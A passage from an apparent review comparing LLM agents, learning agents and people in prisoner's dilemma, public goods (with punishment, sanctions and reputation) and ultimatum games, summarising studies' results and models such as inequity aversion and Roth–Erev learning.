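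GPT-4 earned 90 points by continuing to defect against the program that defected once, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving immediately. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. It became more forgiving when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. People also became more forgiving in an earlier experiment with the same kind of message. Other changes had less effect. Joint cooperation with the one-time defector stayed at 10% or below when they renamed the options, reordered them or replaced points with dollars, and it exceeded 10% only in two versions with coins.

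GPT-4 also showed no last-round effect. It kept cooperating with a cooperative partner in round ten, when defecting would have earned two more points at no risk. Akata and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to perform backward induction. But a player can choose to defect in the last round without it, simply by recognizing that defection earns more when no rounds follow, and GPT-4 did defect when promised that its partner would cooperate. A habit of continuing whatever has worked so far would explain its play equally well. Affonso has since examined last-round play in 25 newer models.

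Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds against GPT-4. They told participants that their partner would be either a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. With some participants, GPT-4 had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. This raised joint cooperation slightly and made people more likely to believe they were playing a person, but it did not change their average score. Since nobody played another person, the experiment can't show whether people treated GPT-4 differently from a human partner.

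### Fixed and changing partners over 100 rounds

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, which appeared in October 2026, makes a longer comparison using five small open models: Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B. The human data come from a 2022 experiment in which 92 people played 100 rounds with the same partner and 96 played with changing partners. Each player earned 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 4 and the partner 0. The models received the same payoffs, with the choices labelled blue and yellow, and an instruction to act as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies.

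| Player | Cooperation, fixed partner | Cooperation, changing partners | Points, fixed partner | Points, changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | 212 | 157 |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% | 289 | 270 |
| Phi | 28.0% | 50.0% | 177 | 248 |

People cooperated almost twice as often when they kept the same partner as when their partner changed. Falcon and Gemma each cooperated in more than 87% of rounds in both conditions. Unlike people, Llama and Phi cooperated more when the partner changed.

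A player earns 3 points whenever the partner cooperates and 1 point for each of their own defections. Phi's point totals imply that its partner cooperated in about a third of rounds when the partner was fixed and in nearly two thirds when it supposedly changed. The fixed partner was another copy of Phi, and both copies could see the history of play, so they may have been retaliating against each other. When the partner supposedly changed, Phi played a copy with no memory and had no record of a particular opponent's past play to retaliate against. Phi's low cooperation with a fixed partner could therefore result from reciprocity rather than a failure to value a lasting relationship.

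Qwen's results are also hard to interpret because its partner never defected. Its perfect cooperation is equally consistent with tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation. The study did not measure how the models responded to particular outcomes, and it ran each model only once in each condition. The prompt also used the phrase "many rounds" without giving a number, so the results provide no evidence about last-round play.

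### People and GPT-5.2, with and without conversation

Researchers need partners who sometimes defect to observe how a cooperative model reciprocates. Anwar and Georgalos used human partners in their experiment with GPT-5.2. The participants were 234 students, who played at laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham between March and June 2026 and knew whether they faced the model or another student. GPT-5.2 started each supergame with no memory of earlier ones. Some participants could chat freely with their partner before each supergame, some before every round, and some not at all. Each received £5 plus their earnings from one randomly chosen supergame, at 8 pence a point.

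| Partner and conversation | Participants | Participants' own cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no conversation | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, before each supergame | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

Without conversation, cooperation broke down in 64% of supergames, and the person was the first to defect in 99.6% of these. Participants cooperated in the first round of 50–65% of supergames, depending on how far the session had progressed, while GPT-5.2 did so almost every time. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that about 40% of participants followed a strategy of always defecting. Against a partner that retaliates by playing tit for tat, that strategy earns an expected 105 points per supergame under the study's payoffs, compared with 150 for constant cooperation.

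Without conversation, GPT-5.2 nearly always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the supergame ended. Anwar and Georgalos see this as consistent with GPT-4's unforgiving play, but they estimate that tit for tat accounted for 90% of GPT-5.2's play in this condition and grim trigger for less than 8%. A tit-for-tat player punishes for as long as its partner defects, so long punishments are expected when many partners never return to cooperation. GPT-5.2's play therefore appears much more forgiving than GPT-4's.

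GPT-5.2 also punished defections more consistently than people did. Human players in the experiment punished 32–72% of defections, depending on the condition, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. The model was more generous than the average person at the start of a supergame and stricter after a defection.

A single conversation before the supergame raised participants' cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. However, the students who chatted with GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster, and those who played it in silence were in Birmingham. Cooperation rates can differ considerably between groups of students, so the change of location could account for part of the increase. It is unlikely to account for all of it, since experiments between people also find large effects of conversation. In one experiment with the same nominal payoffs, but with random errors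 in carrying out choices, conversation before each supergame raised cooperation by 53 points, and letting people talk before every round added another 11. Later conversations with GPT-5.2 had fewer breakdowns in cooperation to repair, because it rarely defected first.

When they could talk before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The difference was borderline statistically significant and shrank to three points in the last three supergames. The experiment didn't have people play each other without conversation, so it can't show whether they exploit a silent machine more readily than a silent person.

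Anwar and Georgalos also report that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2. They estimate that tit for tat accounted for 40% of strategies against a person and none against GPT-5.2, while unconditional cooperation accounted for 15% against a person and 40% against GPT-5.2. The evidence for this is thin, because strategies that begin with cooperation look the same until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds against GPT-5.2 in this condition came after a defection, compared with 28.5% of rounds between people. The difference in unconditional cooperation also narrowly missed statistical significance.

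When people talked to each other, the typical message was two words long and only 3% of messages stated a rule for the game, compared with 21% of people's messages before a supergame with GPT-5.2. In conversations with GPT-5.2, players who promised to cooperate if their partner cooperated kept their word in 94–98% of the cases in which the partner did so. Players who threatened, before a round, to punish a defection carried out the threat in only half of the 108 cases in which the partner defected. The figures on promises and threats combine people's messages with the model's, so they don't show how often people alone were bluffing.

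## Public goods games: falling contributions, punishment and reputation

In a two-player game, a player can respond to a defection by defecting against the person responsible. In the standard public goods game, withholding a contribution hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider, so members can't target the free rider alone. In the baseline that Bin Tareaf uses, human contributions start near half of the endowment and fall to 15% by round ten, or from about 10 points to 3 in the game with 20 points.

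### Conditional cooperators and free riders

To explain why contributions fall, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how people's contributions depend on what others give. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table with what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20 points. In each group, a die picked one member whose table determined that member's contribution, so every entry could affect real earnings. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation, and a selfish student would have entered zero in all 21 cases.

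Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the procedure with 140 students and found a similar mix of types.

| Type of contributor | Share of the 44 students | Share of the 140 students |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more | 50% | 55% |
| Free riders, who give nothing whatever others do | 30% | 23% |
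| "Hump-shaped" contributors, who give more up to a point and then less | 14% | 12% |
| Others | 7% | 10% |

Most conditional cooperators give slightly less than they expect others to give. In the first experiment, only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and only 11.9% of the entries in conditional cooperators' contribution tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. Even a small bias is enough to make contributions fall. If everyone gives half the endowment in the first round and then 90% of the previous round's average, the contribution in round n is 0.50 × 0.9^(n − 1) of the endowment.

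| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of endowment | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Contributions in this group end close to the human figure of 0.15, even though nobody is a free rider and nobody learns anything about the payoffs. Free riders make the fall steeper. If three members match the others' average exactly and the fourth never gives anything, each of the three sees two people giving and one giving nothing. Each therefore cuts back by a third every round, from 10 points to just under 2 by round five.

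Contributions in human groups usually fall more slowly than that, partly because people revise their expectations gradually. Fischbacher and Gächter also had their students play ten rounds in changing groups and state, for a small reward, what they expected the others to give. Each student's expectation was a weighted average of what others had given in the previous round and what the student had expected for that round. Contributions and expectations fell in all six sessions, and contributions were nearly always lower than expectations. According to Fischbacher and Gächter, the decline does not depend on free riders, because contributions would fall even if everyone were an imperfect conditional cooperator.

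### Learning to free ride

*The stability of conditional cooperation* describes a rival account, in which most people are self-interested but need time to understand the game. In this account, early contributions are a mixture of noise and confusion, and they fall as players gradually learn that giving costs them money.

Experiments with computer players offer evidence for learning. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people moved towards the choice that earned them most even when the other group members were computers playing at random. Random play does not become less generous over time, so disappointment with others cannot explain the change. People learned even in groups of twelve, and even when they got back 0.8 of each point they contributed and so lost only 0.2 points by contributing it.

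Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West's meta-analysis of 237 public goods games also fits this account. People learned to defect faster when it was easier to see that defection paid, according to *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, which cites the analysis. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* gives learning the larger role, as its title indicates.

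The main evidence against a pure learning account is an experiment that the economist James Andreoni published in 1988, in which contributions recovered when he restarted the game. Players who had learned that giving loses money should still have known this after the restart, whereas conditional cooperators might well give their group a second chance. The contribution tables are also evidence against simple confusion, because all 44 students in the 2001 experiment had first answered ten questions about the game correctly.

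The two accounts are compatible, and each has evidence that the other cannot easily explain. The experiment with random computers shows that people can learn to give less without being disappointed in anyone, and the restart shows that learning does not explain all of the decline. How much each account explains probably depends on the experiment. The 2001 explanation assumes that people's willingness to match others does not change with experience. To check this, Fischbacher and colleagues asked their students to fill in the table again afterwards. The results were almost identical, but those students had played only one round.

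### Simple agents over ten rounds

Bin Tareaf ran a simple agent for each account in SILICA's public goods game. Contributions by a conditional-cooperator model based on the 2001 experiment fell from 0.48 of the endowment to 0.07, somewhat further than people's do. Contributions by the Roth–Erev learner, which repeats choices that have earned high payoffs, fell by only 0.03.

The contrast favours conditional cooperation, but less strongly than it first appears. The conditional-cooperator model has the human pattern of response built in, while the learner has to discover everything from its own payoffs. In ten rounds it can try fewer than half of the 21 possible contributions, and each payoff also depends on what three other players gave. People have read the rules and can work out that keeping a point earns more than giving it away, so they may learn much faster than this agent.

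Cooperation among Q-learning agents can also start near half and decline, but the agents respond to others differently from people. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, put 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played with its four neighbours and chose whether to contribute. About half contributed at first, then cooperation fell and levelled off. It survived only when the multiplier on the common pool exceeded about 3.29, so that in a group of five each contributed point returned more than about 0.66 to every member. People contribute for many rounds even when a point returns only 0.4.

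The agents that still cooperated did so mainly when most of their neighbours had defected, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation. They had learned that payoffs are low in a neighbourhood of only defectors and that contributing can sometimes get them out of that situation. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their agents with human data, and the agents resemble people only in the general shape of the curve.

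### Why most LLMs do not decline

Most of the LLMs in SILICA start by contributing about as much as people do, but then raise their contributions, whereas people lower theirs. Of the eleven models with enough data, seven gave more in round ten than in round one, three gave the same, and one gave less.

| Player | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.15 |
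| Conditional-cooperator model | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Phi3-mini | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Qwen3-32B was the only model whose contributions fell. The fall of 0.15 resembles the human pattern in direction, but the model started at the level where people finish. Model size does not explain the differences either. The larger models ended with lower contributions in the Qwen3 family, but the larger model ended with higher contributions in the Qwen2.5 family.

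Contributions can rise even if agents are not much more generous than people. If everyone gives 105% of the previous round's average instead of 90%, contributions starting at 0.50 reach 0.78 by round ten, about where three of the models end up. A slight tendency to give more than others, repeated over nine rounds, could therefore account for much of the gap. SILICA's averages are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

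Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, also found no overall decline. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each size, Teo varied the temperature, the wording, the numerical precision of the weights, and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions, giving 360 combinations in all. In the human data, from 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, contributions fell by 0.91 points per round. The models' average contributions rose at every size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 points per round. The few combinations in which contributions fell all used the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording, and even the steepest decline, 0.63 points per round, was smaller than the human one. SILICA includes two Qwen 2.5 models, so the studies overlap, but results from its other models show that the rise is not limited to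 that family.

Teo interprets the result using level-k theory. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. On Teo's account, an LLM recognises the type of game, retrieves a level for it and keeps to that level, instead of revising its expectations as people do.

Teo tested part of this account with a version of the contribution table, telling the model in the prompt what the others would give and measuring how much more it gave for each extra point they gave. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 points more, depending on temperature, the 7-billion model 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70. Teo's range for human conditional cooperators is 0.5 to 0.7. The largest model can thus respond to others about as strongly as people do, but its contributions don't fall over the rounds. Teo takes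 this as a sign that the model doesn't apply its response from one round to the next.

Rising or steady contributions are not enough to show that an agent has stopped responding to others. A simpler explanation may be that it gives a lot even when they give nothing. Suppose every member of a group gives a fixed amount plus 0.6 points for each point that the others gave on average in the previous round. If the fixed amount is 1 point, contributions that start at 10 fall to about 2.6 by round ten. If it is 6 points, they rise to about 15, even though the players respond to one another just as strongly.

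The last round provides better evidence for Teo's account. When the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model gave its usual amount at every temperature but one, whereas people tend to give less. The instruction-tuned version did, however, give 1.8 to 3.3 points more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed. Teo notes that the newer commercial models in Affonso's tests do defect in the last round, so failing to react to the final round may be limited to smaller models.

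### Punishment in human groups

Costly punishment lets players target free riders individually. After seeing everyone's contributions, each player can pay to reduce another's earnings. In a common version, every point spent removes three from the target. A player who withholds all 20 points gains 12 by doing so, so four punishment points cancel the gain. But the punisher bears the cost, while everyone in the group benefits if the free rider starts contributing. A selfish player would leave the punishing to others, so a group of selfish players would not punish at all.

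People punish free riders, and this raises contributions in many groups. In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's 2000 experiment, contributions in groups that stayed together rose towards the full endowment once members could punish one another. In their 2002 experiment, players met new partners every round, so a punisher could not benefit from the target's later contributions. Players punished free riders anyway, and contributions rose. Teo puts the effect of punishment on people's contributions at about 12 points, with final-round contributions of 3.0 without punishment and 15.2 with it.

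Punishment seems to sustain cooperation more through the loss of money than through the disapproval it expresses. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* compared punishment with disapproval that had no effect on earnings. People may respond to both at first, but disapproval was less effective at sustaining cooperation over time. This fits the learning account, in which players stop responding to signals that turn out not to affect their earnings.

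Some players punish people who contributed as much as they did, or more. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported this antisocial punishment in 2008, after running the game in 16 cities around the world. It was rare in some places and common in others, where it was strong enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. One explanation is that punished free riders take revenge on the contributors they suspect of punishing them. A human baseline for punishment therefore depends heavily on where the experiment took place, and the 12-point effect is at the favourable end of the range.

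### Punishment among LLMs

In SILICA, the option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

Spending on punishment was large enough to destroy most of the value of cooperating. The median model spent 2.5 points per agent per round. Each point spent also takes three from another player, so the group loses about 10 points per agent per round. Moving from no contributions to full contributions gains each player only 12 points.

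Without punishment, many of SILICA's models were already contributing most of their endowment by the final round, so punishment could raise contributions only a little. Contributions in human groups without punishment end near 0.15, which leaves much more room for improvement. This difference could explain why punishment did not raise the models' contributions, but not why those contributions fell. The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of cause, because agents might punish more when contributions are already falling.

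None of the models in Teo's experiment was near the maximum, so limited room for contributions to rise is much less of a problem. The table shows final-round contributions out of 20 for the instruction-tuned models under neutral wording. The last column gives the change in punishment received for each extra point the target contributed, so a positive number means the models punished higher contributors more.

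| Player | Without punishment | With punishment | Punishment per extra point contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

At every model size, contributions were slightly lower with punishment. Three of the models punished generous players more than free riders, which would discourage contributions if the targets responded at all. The largest model targeted low contributors, as people in St. Gallen mostly do, but punishment did not raise its contributions either, so poor targeting does not fully explain the result.

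The models' antisocial punishment doesn't look like revenge. How much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it handed out in the next. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters singled out high contributors in round one, before they had received any punishment themselves. The 7-billion-parameter model did the reverse in that round. The pattern also changed when Teo renamed the punishment a "deduction" or a "fee". Teo treats the targeting as a secondary result that needs replication. The software counted any reply it could not read as a decision not to punish, so the models may have punished more than it recorded.

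### Choosing a group with sanctions

In most experiments the researcher decides whether players can punish. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let people choose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. Many began in the group without sanctions, but nearly all had moved to the other by the end. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment for LLMs. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. In the group with sanctions, agents could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward added one token to the target's earnings, and each token spent on punishment removed three.

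Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the agents who had joined the group. With all seven in one group, each contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to the giver, compared with 0.4 in the standard game, so the incentive to free ride was stronger.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
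| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the best models reach the same outcome as people in a different way. Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people and nearly always chose the group with sanctions. But every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often.

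The match with people is weaker than it appears, because the human figure for joining the group with sanctions comes from the final rounds, while the models' figures cover all 15. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 99.6%, so it must have chosen that group almost every time from the start. People switched to it after finding that the group without sanctions worked badly. The model ended up in the same group without having to switch, so its behaviour is no evidence that it learned from a failing group.

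The results also do not establish that sanctions kept contributions high. The agents chose their own group, and a generous model might have given as much in either one. Medium-effort o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and still contributed little more than half. The share of punishments was small partly because a group without free riders has few obvious targets. In the groups of Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, no agent ever gave 5 tokens or fewer. This does not explain the behaviour of o1-mini, which gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions and still rewarded more than it punished.

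The four models without special reasoning training became more cooperative or stayed highly cooperative over the 15 rounds. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed. The low- and medium-effort versions of o3-mini kept giving about the same amount whatever happened, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection. The last two models completed only one run each, so their averages are unreliable. All of the reasoning models contributed less than the others. Li and Shirado also found this difference in other games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*.

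These results may look so much better than SILICA's and Teo's partly because players could reward each other, whereas SILICA and Teo allowed only punishment. A reward moves one token from one player to another without reducing the group's total, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total. Models that use sanctions freely therefore do little damage if most of their sanctions are rewards.

### Reputation in Clean Up

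In a standard public goods game, players contribute by entering a number, but groups outside the laboratory also have to work out who does what, where and when. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) studies this with Clean Up, a task that resembles a simple video game. Five players move around a grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. They earn a point for each apple they collect. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly. Cleaning the river helps everyone, but a player who is cleaning can't pick apples. Players can also give up points to fine one another.

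The human data confirm the conflict between private and group interests. Players who cleaned more than the rest of their group collected fewer apples than the others, while groups that cleaned more collected more overall. When everyone did a reasonable amount of cleaning, each collected about 372 apples per episode, compared with 110 when nobody did. A lone free rider collected 466. A lone cleaner collected about 150, which was still more than when nobody cleaned. A player in Clean Up can therefore gain by cleaning when nobody else will, whereas contributing in the standard game always costs the giver money.

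McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition, each with its own neural network. Agents that maximise only their own apples generally fail to cooperate in such games, so the researchers added a reward for reputation. In words, the total reward is

apples − α × (amount by which the agent has cleaned less than average) − β × (amount by which it has cleaned more than average).

Only one penalty applies at a time. α varied between agents from 2.4 to 3.0, and β from 0.16 to 0.20. With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, an agent one unit below the group's average loses 2.7, and an agent one unit above it loses 0.18. The first penalty represents a dislike of looking worse than others, and the second a much weaker dislike of being exploited. The weight of past cleaning falls by 3% at every step, so an agent has to keep cleaning to keep its reputation.

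The researchers compared these agents with 120 people, who played in groups of five for money. In the identifiable condition, each person had a different colour and everyone could see how much each player had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the others looked alike and people saw only their own total. Each group played seven episodes in each condition. Identifiable agents received information about everyone's cleaning, while anonymous agents received it only for players within nine squares.

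Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. This is unsurprising for the agents, because the added reward directly penalises them for falling behind a group they can observe. How the players organised the work is a better test, because the reward does not depend on where or in what order they clean. McKee and colleagues examined two ways of sharing the cleaning: territoriality, in which each player looks after a separate part of the river, and turn-taking, in which players go to the river one after another and clean in overlapping areas.

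The model predicted that groups would be less territorial and take turns more when their members were identifiable, and the human groups changed in the same two ways. Among both people and agents, groups that took turns more also earned more. One plausible reason for the increase in turn-taking is the reputation reward. An agent whose recent cleaning has fallen behind has a strong incentive to go to the river, and once it has caught up, it does better to return to the apples while someone else cleans. But the reward would also permit a fair division into territories, so it does not fully explain why groups took turns instead.

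Being identifiable changed the agents' behaviour in the same direction as people's, which is harder to achieve than matching an average. It is unclear how closely the size of the change matched. McKee and colleagues used different settings for people and agents, including the growth rate of apples, the length of an episode and the size of the fines, because people react more slowly than agents. The agents also trained for 100 million steps, while each person played 14 episodes of about two minutes after a short tutorial.

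The result shows that concern for reputation can produce the human pattern, but people may have had other reasons for behaving that way. When players can identify each other, they can also fine a particular free rider or clean in return for someone else's turn. An experiment that revealed everyone's cleaning but removed the fines would help separate concern for reputation from fear of punishment.

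## Offers and rejections in the ultimatum game

A responder who refuses an offer gives up points to punish the proposer, much as players in public goods games do to punish free riders. If the players are dividing 100 points, refusing an offer of 20 takes 80 points from the proposer, or four for each point the responder gives up. Refusing an offer of 40 takes 60 points, or one and a half for each point given up. A lower offer is therefore more unequal, and the responder gives up less to punish it.

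### What people offer and refuse

Werner Güth and colleagues published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Their German participants divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. Of the 79 offers, 61% were between 40% and 50% of the sum and 8% were below 20%. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt combined these results with those of later experiments. Across 875 offers, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% were very low. Hardly anyone offered more than half. Responders often refused low offers, and refused less often as offers rose.

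Three of the compiled studies ran the game with both a small and a large pie. In the table, a low offer is one below 20% of the pie, or below 25% in the Slovak study.

| Country and pie | Number of offers | Offers of 40–50% | Low offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 40,000 rupiah | 35 | 66% | 0% |
| Indonesia, 200,000 rupiah | 37 | 57% | 5% |
| United States, $10 | 24 | 83% | 0% |
| United States, $100 | 27 | 74% | 4% |
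| Slovakia, 60 koruna | 240 | 75% | 0.4% |
| Slovakia, 1,500 koruna | 250 | 69% | 8% |

The larger Indonesian pie was worth three months' income to the participants, yet most proposers offered at least 40%. Offers became slightly less equal in all three countries as the pie grew. The Indonesian and American differences depend on a few proposers, but Oosterbeek and colleagues found the same tendency in a meta-analysis of many more experiments.

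Offers and rejections also differ between countries. In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the game in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Each proposer divided 1,000 tokens ten times, with a different responder each time. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) reports that in the first round, proposers in every country most often demanded 500 tokens for themselves. By the tenth round, the most common demand was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but had risen to 600 in Israel and to either 550 or 600 in Japan. American and Slovenian responders also refused significantly more often than Japanese and Israeli ones. The difference seems to lie partly in what responders would accept, because greedier proposers alone should have led to more refusals in Israel and Japan.

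Some responders even refuse generous offers. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, describes experiments in Papua New Guinea in which responders commonly rejected offers of more than half the money. They may have disliked unequal results even when they benefited, or wanted to avoid owing a large gift in return.

### A dislike of unequal outcomes

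Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people are willing to give up money to make payoffs more equal, a preference they called inequity aversion. With two players, a player's utility is

own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the other is behind).

Only one penalty applies at a time. The model assumes people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. It also assumes β is at least zero, and below one because a player with β = 1 would throw away money just to reduce a lead.

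The acceptance threshold follows directly. Suppose the pie is 1 and the responder is offered a share s of less than half. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which gives a utility of zero. Accepting gives the responder s and leaves the proposer ahead by 1 − 2s. The responder therefore accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1, the responder's acceptance threshold is one third of the pie. At that offer, the responder gains a third of the pie but gets a third less than the proposer, so the gain and the penalty cancel. The threshold stays below one half however large α becomes.

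Fehr and Schmidt chose four values of α, and the share of people with each, to fit the results of ultimatum experiments. The last column shows what a selfish proposer who knew these shares would earn on average from a pie of 100.

| α | Acceptance threshold | Share of people | Chance that an offer at this threshold succeeds | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30 |
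| 0.5 | 1/4 | 30% | 60% | 45 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 30% | 90% | 60 |
| 4 | 4/9 | 10% | 100% | 56 |

A selfish proposer does best by offering a third. Proposers who dislike being ahead offer more, and those with β above 0.5 offer half. Under Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, 40% of people would offer half, 30% four ninths and 30% a third. The average offer would then be 43%, close to the human average of 40%. But responders would refuse only 3% of offers, because only the 10% with α = 4 would refuse an offer of a third. People refuse about 16%. Part of the gap may arise because real proposers have to guess what responders will accept, whereas the proposers in this calculation know how likely each offer is to be accepted.

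Fehr and Schmidt fitted α and β to the ultimatum game, so other games test their model better. Roth and colleagues also ran a market game in which nine proposers competed to make one responder the best offer. In all four countries, the responder was getting nearly all the money within about six rounds. The model predicts this even if every proposer strongly dislikes inequality, because a proposer who offers less cannot prevent an unequal result and only loses the deal to someone else.

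In a French experiment, the proposer made one offer to several competing responders, and a refusal by one achieved nothing if another accepted. By the last round, 71% of responders had set their acceptance threshold at zero. People's thresholds therefore depend on what a refusal can achieve.

### The proposer's intentions

In the theory of inequity aversion, only the final payoffs matter. Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993 that people also reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, separated the two explanations by holding an offer constant and changing what else the proposer could have offered. The proposer chose between two divisions of 10 points, one that always gave 8 to the proposer and 2 to the responder, and another that varied.

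| The proposer's alternative (proposer, responder) | Responders who refused 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| None: both options were 8–2 | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Responders were nearly five times as likely to refuse 8–2 when the proposer had passed over an equal split as when the only alternative was to keep everything. If they cared only about payoffs, the refusal rate would be the same in every row. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumed shares, it would be 70%, the proportion of people with α above one third, who would refuse 8–2 each time. Intentions don't explain every refusal, because 18% of responders still refused when the proposer had no choice. Some apparently objected to the inequality itself.

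Fehr and Schmidt accepted in 1999 that intentions matter, but left them out of their equations because Rabin's theory was much harder to apply and did not cover markets or larger groups. Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* gives a third account, which assumes that responders become angry with proposers who reveal too little concern for others. This fits the table reasonably well, since choosing 8–2 reveals selfishness when the alternative is 5–5 but some generosity when it is 10–0.

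### Responders who learn slowly

Roth and Erev explained the persistence of fair offers without assuming any concern for fairness. Their learner is the same one that Bin Tareaf ran in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game. In their simplified ultimatum game, the pie is 10. The proposer demands between 1 and 9 for itself, and the responder chooses the largest demand it will accept. Each player stores a number q, called a propensity, for each possible action. After each round,

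new q of the action taken = old q + payoff received,

and the other propensities stay the same. The probability of choosing an action is its q divided by the sum of all the q's.

Suppose a proposer's nine propensities start out equal and add up to 10, so each demand has a probability of 11%. If the proposer demands 5 and the responder accepts, that propensity rises from 1.11 to 6.11, the total rises to 15, and the probability of demanding 5 again becomes 41%. If the proposer demands 9 and the responder refuses, the payoff is zero and no propensities change. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 earns only 1 point, which raises the probability of that choice from 11% to 19%. Learning slows with experience. Once the propensities add up to 100, earning 5 points from a typical action makes it only about four percentage points more likely.

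The incentives to learn differ greatly between the two roles. The next table gives average payoffs at the start, when both players choose at random among their nine actions.

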